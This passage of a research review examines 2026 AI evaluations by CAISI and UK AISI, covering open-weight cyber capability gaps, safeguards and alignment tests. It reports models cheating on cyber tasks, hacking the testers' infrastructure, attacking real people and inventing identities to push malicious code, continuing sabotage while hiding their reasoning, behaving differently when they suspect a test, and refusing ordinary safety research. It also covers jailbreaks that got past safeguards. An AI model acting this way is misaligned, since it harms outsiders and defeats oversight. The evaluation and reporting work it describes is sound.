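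CAISI called GLM-5.2's overall performance on safeguards and security "mixed". The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which covers another evaluation of the same model, described open-weight models as far behind on safety. The verdicts differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. In CAISI's tests of hijacking and jailbreaking, GLM-5.2 looks better than earlier Chinese models but worse than American closed models in most of the tests.

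### American models with their safeguards switched off

The appendix to the GLM-5.2 report distinguishes model-level safeguards, which are refusals trained into the model, from system-level safeguards, which are filters around it, such as classifiers that screen requests and replies. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of three American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the system-level safeguards disabled, because refusals would have lowered the scores. The public versions of these models have the filters on.

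An ordinary customer could not have run these tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders. NIST had said that developers often supply CAISI with versions that have reduced safeguards, and the appendix names three such models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. GPT-5.5's scores in the V4 Pro report match those in the GLM-5.2 report after rounding, so CAISI probably had a version of GPT-5.5 without filters by the spring.

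All of CAISI's published model reports have been about Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured how well Mythos Preview, an unreleased American model, could build exploits with its outer safeguards turned off. Mythos Preview captured 57% of the flags on ExploitBench.

For the security and safeguard tests, CAISI switched the filters back on to match what the public gets, and left out Mythos Preview. It tested GLM-5.2 without filters because someone running the weights at home would not have them. The comparison therefore fairly reflects the products as people use them, but it does not isolate how well each company trained its model to refuse, since some of the American advantage may come from the filters.

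### UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers the same two models, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but only in cyber. AISI used 70 separate tasks, from technical non-expert to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also used a group of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. The main range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

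AISI looked for the closed models with the most similar results and counted the months between the release dates, instead of fitting an ability score.

| Model | Separate tasks | 32-step range |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Like Opus 4.6 (4 months earlier) | Like Opus 4.5 (under 7 months earlier) |
| V4 Pro | Like Opus 4.5 (5 months earlier) | Below Sonnet 4.5 (7 months earlier) |

AISI summed this up as a gap of four to seven months, down from the six to ten it measured internally through most of 2025. The upper figure slightly understates V4 Pro's lag. On the range, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even at release, so its lag on that test must be at least seven months. AISI considered the range results weaker evidence because there were few ranges and a model might stall for lack of long-term planning as easily as for lack of hacking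 skill.

These figures don't contradict CAISI's eight-month gap, which applies to V4 Pro across five domains, because the lower end of AISI's estimate comes from GLM-5.2, a newer model, in cyber alone. Both institutes measured GLM-5.2's cyber skills and found them close to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, while AISI compared open models with closed ones, but this difference mattered little because the leading open-weight models were Chinese and the leading closed ones were American.

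Other estimates vary as much. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of overall capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases that figure on another Epoch index and on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. The gap is therefore wider in cyber than overall on Epoch's indices, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The evidence supports a lag of several months, but it does not firmly show whether open-weight models are closest to closed ones in cyber.

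A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 was four months behind, matching a model from February. But between February and June, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever recorded, and GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench was well under half of Mythos Preview's. AISI cautioned that its estimate is not a prediction of whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. This matters because AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

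### What CAISI dropped, and its report on GLM-5.3

The GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship, cost or adoption. The closest it comes to covering adoption is some financial background on Z.ai, including revenue of $105 million in 2025. AISI's study provides some information on cost, estimating that a full-length run on a cyber range at advertised prices costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For an attacker who can tolerate many failed runs, a lower price may make up for some lack of skill.

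Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about the absence of censorship results in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August 2026. Khanna (2026) pointed out that the AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models' alignment with party talking points, and asked whether CAISI would test future models for this. The plan told CAISI to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", which gives it considerable discretion. CAISI stopped publishing results on the subject after its 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, but it may have continued testing.

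CAISI's later reports were even narrower. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, in July, and its assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, dealt only with cyber. According to Fasano and colleagues, the latter found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, still got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was comparing GLM-5.3 with its own products, so a government test of the same safeguards would be stronger evidence.

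## Britain's tests of whether models misbehave unprompted, 2025 and 2026

Between November 2025 and September 2026, UK AISI published four pieces of work on whether models misbehave when neither a user nor an attacker has asked them to. CAISI's reports on Chinese models instead tested abilities and defences against attackers.

An autonomy test, such as the "Avoid Shutdown" tasks that UK AISI gave o1, measures what a model can do by itself. An alignment evaluation gives the model a job that contains an opportunity to misbehave and measures how often the model takes it. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* called this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring ability.

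Testers can push a model as hard as they like when checking whether it can do something, because one genuine success shows that it can. When they measure what it tends to do, they have to be careful about pushing, since pressure can change the tendency, and they need many runs to estimate a rate. Even if the model never misbehaves in those runs, it might do so in a situation nobody tried.

| Published | Models | Released when tested? | Behaviour |
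|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; GPT-5 | All but Opus 4.5 | Sabotaging safety research |
| 27 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Only Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Starting or continuing such sabotage |
| 21 July 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Not stated | Cheating on cyber tasks |
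| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No | Attacking targets outside the task |

### Sabotage of safety research, November 2025

AI companies already use models as research assistants, including for work meant to make later models safer. A model that secretly did this work badly could weaken the safeguards of later models. UK AISI wanted to know whether current models would deliberately do such work badly.

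UK AISI built its test on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model tests another. The testing model follows a written scenario, playing the user and simulating the tools' output. UK AISI used Sonnet 4.5 for this role, although it was also one of the models under test. The institute added an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that the tested model appeared to be working inside Anthropic.

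The full technical report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), lists four things that varied between scenarios: the aim of the research, the type of work, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. In one combination, the model has to write training data that would make it less inclined to preserve itself, which it would have an obvious reason to do badly if it cared about its own survival.

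UK AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs. Staff reviewed some of these and judged them all false alarms, mostly cases where the model had a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. They could not completely rule out that some were sabotage, since deliberately poor work can look just like an honest mistake.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused outright to do the research. Their stated reasons included that models should be able to report wrongdoing and that an AI system should not help to train itself without human oversight. The aim of the research had the most effect on whether they refused. Removing the threat to the model itself did not change the overall refusal rate, which is some evidence against self-preservation as the main motive. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused much less often.

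Sonnet 4.5 also declined to help a researcher at UK AISI format the text of the scenarios because the research involved deception.

An open refusal is less dangerous than sabotage because the user knows the work has not been done. But refusals also limit what the test can show, since a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it. The finding of no sabotage is therefore based only on the tasks the models accepted.

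### Starting sabotage and continuing it, April 2026

In UK AISI's next round, the models worked alone in all 297 scenarios. According to AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, none of the four Claude models began any sabotage. The two newest, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, almost never refused, which makes the result more informative than the one from November.

Finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios is still compatible with a low rate of sabotage. A model that sabotaged 1% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of completing all 297 scenarios, once each, without a single case, since 0.99²⁹⁷ ≈ 0.05. A 1% rate would matter to a company that gives a model thousands of research tasks. The calculation assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of real work, which nobody has established.

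A new test placed models partway through a sabotage attempt. Another model had generated the earlier reasoning and actions, which were presented to the tested model as its own history. The tested model could then correct the problem or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

UK AISI also compared the models' reasoning with what they presented to the user. In cases where the earlier history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute did not know the cause.

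AISI regards the continuation test as less direct evidence, because a model may rarely meet such a situation in practice. One could arise when several models share a project and one inherits another's unfinished work. The test does distinguish Opus 4.7 from Mythos Preview, which both scored zero when they had to start the sabotage themselves. It is unknown whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it in some untested situation.

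### Cheating on cyber tasks, July 2026

UK AISI's cheating study began as a by-product of capability testing. AISI's cyber tasks ask a model to hack, but only within a defined scope. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A language model searched the records of each run for cheating, and because it may have missed some cases, the reported rates are lower bounds.

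All five models cheated in some of their 475 runs each. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. If the runs are independent, each rate has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be. UK AISI saw no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

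A single rate combines very different acts. Some models searched the internet for a published solution. Others attacked systems that were not part of the exercise, including the machine they were running on. In the most extreme case, UK AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

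The institute did not assume that models that cheated meant to deceive, and some may have misunderstood the rules. When it questioned them afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, though in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Questioning models and reading their reasoning are therefore not reliable ways to detect cheating.

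UK AISI has people check the records behind its published capability results for cheating. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised a score.

### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July, a week after the cheating study appeared, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in 10 of these runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert.

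The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took them in one of its 35 runs (3%). Mythos 5 was not on general release. Anthropic offered it by invitation for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

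In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

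No agent had broken out of its test environment. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, which was common practice for measuring a model's full ability. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. In several runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no solution within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

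UK AISI concluded that the agents had acted this way to complete their task, and that they had used deception without being asked to. It called this the clearest real-world sign so far of risks around autonomy and deception. But it could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, because it had seen only a small number of events under unusual conditions. It has since tightened its rules on internet access and begun to introduce monitoring that can block an agent during a run. iTnews reported that UK AISI had also searched about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour.

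The earlier tests had given only partial warning. UK AISI's sabotage tests found no unprompted misbehaviour in Mythos Preview, but they covered a different model and a different kind of misconduct. The cheating study was more relevant because it recorded a model attacking the institute's own infrastructure from outside. Anthropic, writing about separate incidents that also involved Mythos 5, admitted that its own pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

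### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

UK AISI then turned the incident into a test, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The institute gave OpenAI's newest model difficult cyber challenges in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Language models simulated every system and person, so the agent could not reach a real target. OpenAI's cyber filters were again off. AISI ran the test before the model's release on 3 September and published the report on 28 September.

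Constantin (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations. As in the incident, the model invented identities and tried to get malicious code into open-source projects, though these projects were simulated. It did so more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes UK AISI's findings with different numbers. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was in or out of bounds, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more explicitly put the internet out of bounds, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. The 12% and the 29.2% can't describe the same runs counted in the same way, so only a comparison of the system card's two figures shows the effect of the instructions.

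That is about a thirtyfold reduction, which suggests that most of the attacks came from a permissive reading of an unclear rule. A clear rule is easy to add, but two attacks remained, and real instructions are often vague. Astra also often recognized when a case was unclear. In runs chosen as more likely to produce attacks, Astra always reasoned about what was in scope. It often asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

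OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI planted a tempting but unauthorised target near some very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned, whereas UK AISI found that Astra attacked outside targets more often. Both results can be right, because alignment scores depend heavily on the scenario, and a ranking of models based on one type of temptation may not hold for another.

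UK AISI also ran its sabotage tests on Astra and found no sabotage of safety research and very few refusals.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so all of the reassuring results above may overstate how well the models behave. Conversely, a model may misbehave because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

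In its November tests, UK AISI counted how often models mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. The early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the institute could not see its reasoning. These counts are a rough guide at best, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, or mention it and then act as if the situation were real.

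UK AISI first responded by making its tests more realistic and studying what revealed them as tests. It took records of its staff's real work with Claude Code, recreated the same jobs in simulation, and asked the Claude models it was testing to tell the real records from the simulated ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulation was fairly convincing. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the situation was so sensitive and the stakes so high.

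Souly and colleagues argue that this second problem may be partly unavoidable and need not invalidate a test. If real work of the same kind would make a model equally suspicious, it should behave the same way in the test as in real use. The argument is reasonable, but they acknowledge that companies probably don't yet use models for many of these high-stakes tasks, so there is little real behaviour to compare with. In April, all four models could still reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. Recognising a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted, but AISI accepted that it could not rule out an effect on its results.

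GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it was sometimes right about the flaws it noticed. UK AISI conceded that if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the target is fake, the results are notably weaker evidence about how it would behave in the real world. This concern matters more for Astra than for the other models tested.

The July incident gave the institute a better answer because the targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently decided that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less prominent problems. The researchers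 recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

This argument is persuasive for bad results, since an agent that too readily concludes its victims are imaginary is dangerous whether or not it is sincere. When a model behaves well, though, investigators still can't tell whether it was trained well or behaved well only because it recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Apollo Research had the same difficulty with Astra, whose reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo did not regard the low rates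 of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

Critics also ask whether testers push models into misbehaving. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a researcher on an Anthropic study of blackmail by AI models describes closing off a model's other options until the harmful one was the best remaining. He adds that the model could always have accepted being replaced. UK AISI's Astra test applies milder pressure of this kind, with hard tasks and a record of failed attempts. Its rates therefore describe behaviour under pressure and probably overstate how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use.

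### CAISI's work on cheating

The American centre, CAISI, has studied some of the same behaviour for a different purpose. In late 2025 it searched the records of its past evaluations and found that models had looked up answers online, disabled the checks in coding tests, and crashed a server instead of exploiting a particular flaw in it as the task required. This last kind of cheating produced at least 4.8% of the results on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. Cheating rates on Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified were well below 1%.

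CAISI's rates aren't comparable with UK AISI's 8% to 14%, because CAISI counted successful cheating and UK AISI counted attempts. CAISI also reported its figures by benchmark, not by model, so they don't show which models are more likely to cheat. It defined cheating by the damage to the measurement, and advised closing loopholes, writing clearer rules and checking the records.

CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models include no alignment evaluation. Their closest test is for agent hijacking, in which an attacker triggers the misbehaviour.

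## Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, 2026: reports on cyber alone

In spring and summer 2026, the institutes published three reports that evaluated new models only on cyber. UK AISI wrote two alone, on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It wrote the third, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with CAISI. This was apparently their first joint report on a single new model since o1. All three reports use "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The Kimi K3 report adds ExploitBench, the exploit-writing benchmark that CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2.

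### Mythos Preview and "The Last Ones"

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* appeared later that month. AISI afterwards called this work "pre-deployment testing", which is accurate in that the general public could not use the model. It did not say when it ran the tests, so they may have come before or after the announcement.

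"The Last Ones" is a 32-step cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours. UK AISI later tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on it. The range has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with network access but no passwords, and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps, grouped into nine milestones, as a chain of scouting the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A model usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, and the software condenses the record of earlier work so the agent can keep going.

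The range measures whether an agent can sustain a long attack, which a capture-the-flag task can't show. The main result is the average number of steps completed. The steps are not equally hard, so a model that reaches step 16 has not necessarily done half the work.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If a finished attempt counts as 32 steps, Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps ((220 − 96)/7).

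Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the control system, so AISI did not take the result as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

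A newer version of Mythos Preview made these results out of date within weeks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. AISI noted that its estimate of the frontier can change noticeably with later versions of the same model.

### GPT-5.5

UK AISI published its report on GPT-5.5 on 30 April 2026. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that the model was generally available by then. Testing must have begun somewhat earlier, because OpenAI had updated its safeguards several times in response to the findings, but it is unclear whether testing began before the model's release.

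The capture-the-flag suite had 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts at the expert level, Mythos Preview in 68.6%, GPT-5.4 in 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 48.6%. All four figures correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each. If that is how UK AISI counted, only three successful attempts separate GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview, and the institute itself put the gap within the margin of error. (Mythos Preview's 68.6% is also lower than the 73% reported earlier in the month, so the two reports probably did not use exactly the same tasks or runs.)

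GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in two of ten attempts. In May, UK AISI gave this result as three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed about 22 steps on average, as did Mythos Preview. Both models failed on "Cooling Tower" before reaching the control system.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models by how often they finish. A model with a true 20% chance of finishing each attempt would finish at most once in about 38% of ten-attempt tests, and three or more times in about 32%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress made in failed attempts.

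UK AISI concluded that these cyber abilities were emerging as a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and programming. The close match between models from two companies fits this explanation, but it could also mean that both companies trained their models heavily on cyber tasks.

The GPT-5.5 report also covered safeguards against cyber misuse. In six hours, UK AISI's researchers developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks for agents. A configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether OpenAI's final version stopped it. The jailbreak is evidence against The Decoder's suggestion that the results showed Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview more widely. If expert attackers needed only six hours to get past the filters, GPT-5.5's general release may have given some of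 them abilities that Anthropic was still restricting.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, before the weights were available. Moonshot later released them under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

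The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and did not explain further. They may have held some tests back to keep them secret, since CAISI normally downloads Chinese open-weight models to its own servers, and sending private tasks to someone else's server could reveal them. UK AISI had said earlier in July that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were released, but its blog listed no such test by the end of October.

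The table sets Kimi K3's results on "The Last Ones" beside those of the other models.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models in July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

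Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models, but it did something no model had done before April. It was also one step ahead of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. If UK AISI ran the range the same way each time, Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind on this test, within the four to seven months the institute had estimated for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### ExploitBench

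An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) contains 41 tasks built from real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The agent gets a description of the flaw, its fix, the source code and the usual debugging tools, so the benchmark measures only the ability to turn a known flaw into an attack.

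ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags for progress towards full control, whereas many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in Lee and Brumley's main experiment. Each model had three attempts per flaw and up to 300 turns per attempt. Kimi K2.6 is an earlier Moonshot model.

| Stage | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
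|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 16 |
| Control memory inside V8's protected area | 4 | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| Locate, read or change memory outside it | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirect the program | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Run code of the attacker's choice | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, on one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's programming tool instead of their standard agent.

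The scoring is hard to cheat. To test whether an exploit can read memory outside the protected area, for example, the grading program hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. It repeats the test three times with different numbers. This precaution is useful because models often cheated on UK AISI's own cyber tasks.

Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in the joint assessment, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading US models 76.2% on average. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20. If every flag applies to every task and counts equally, 32% comes to about five flags per task, which is the number awarded for reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw. Kimi K3 could therefore earn almost a third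 of the credit without completing an attack.

Shen described arbitrary code execution as full control of the target system. That slightly overstates the result, because the test runs V8 in a stand-alone program rather than a complete browser. But the skill has practical value to attackers, who can study a published fix and attack people who have not yet installed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, released after Kimi K3, turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. The exploits covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

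UK AISI and CAISI did not name the leading US models, although UK AISI had named every model in its April reports. The unnamed models were probably newer than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, gave those two 57.2% and 40.7% on ExploitBench, well below the 76.2% in the later report. GLM-5.2's own score differed by only three points between the reports, so a change in the set-up is unlikely to explain the higher score. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are likely candidates. In August, Axios reported that only these two had beaten GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in tests by GLM-5.3's developer. Without the names, readers can't tell how many months the large gap in ability represents.

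### Networks without defenders and limits on tokens

"The Last Ones" has no defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also deliberately included a route to the database. UK AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended company systems where the attacker already has network access. The joint assessment reached the same conclusion about Kimi K3.

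Defenders can make attacks much less successful. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes attacks by AI agents on several other simulated networks. The attackers' success rates ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders, and from 0% to 55% when the researchers added AI agents as defenders. In one scenario, a defender built on Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In another, on a simulated company network, it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. These figures don't transfer directly to "The Last Ones", but they suggest that a score on an undefended range is weak evidence of how an AI agent would perform against a well-defended company.

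The limit of 100 million tokens also lowers scores. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, and AISI expected more computing power to improve its results. The institute's shorter tasks, by contrast, are too easy to show the model's full ability. In May, AISI used them to estimate the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. It allowed only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, partly to keep results comparable with those of older models, but Mythos Preview still solved all six of the longest tasks every time. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate the estimate.

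The evidence for Kimi K3 was also narrow. CAISI calculated the model's overall cyber score with the statistical method it had used for V4 Pro, but used results from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks and more kinds of cyber skill. The institutes acknowledged this with a wider margin of error. That margin reflects having only 41 tasks, but doesn't account for whether performance on one browser component predicts Kimi K3's other cyber skills.

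### Did the tests underrate Kimi K3?

UK AISI had already conceded part of this criticism in its July study of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. It wrote that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates open weight models' maximum capability", because it had not tuned the agents to those models.

Critics online went further. They argued that Kimi K3 uses many tokens and had probably run into the limit before it had shown what it could do, and that the limit is tighter than it looks because it counts text the model has already processed and stored. One critic, judging from personal use, placed Kimi K3 between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, had made a related case in April with GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as an example of strong cyber skills. (A distilled model is one trained on the output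 of another model.)

It is plausible that the token limit held Kimi K3 back, but the joint assessment does not report how often the model reached it. The limit also holds back Kimi K3's competitors. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so raising the limit could widen the gap as easily as close it.

There is better evidence that the agent's design matters. Lee and Brumley repeated their experiment with occasional prompts, for example telling a model that had gone 50 turns without submitting anything to submit what it had. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside V8's protected area on 22 flaws instead of 13, and Kimi K2.6 on three instead of none. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, partly because of technical failures. A single standard agent can thus favour some models over others. But even with the prompts, none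 of the publicly available models achieved arbitrary code execution. Failures in the main experiment also did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, which suggests that models were not simply running out of turns.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also concluded that the best closed models still had a clear advantage over Kimi K3 on the hardest tasks, mainly in staying reliable over long operations. Irregular tested a copy of Kimi K3 that it ran on its own machines. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in the company's set of multi-stage attacks, where GLM-5.2 had solved none. It solved nothing in a harder set of open-ended research on real targets. Irregular is not fully independent of UK AISI, since it helped build the institute's advanced capture-the-flag tasks, but it used different tests and a different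 set-up here, and the models came out in the same order.

Kimi K3's published scores probably understate its ability somewhat, particularly on the long network attack. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0 and 20 tasks on ExploitBench. Running the downloaded model with an agent tuned to it and a much larger budget would show how much of the gap remains.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation could explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyber attacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would see few examples of that skill but still learn a good deal about ordinary programming. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but also with Moonshot having put little effort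 into cyber training. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 more directly, letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios.

### How London and Washington presented the result

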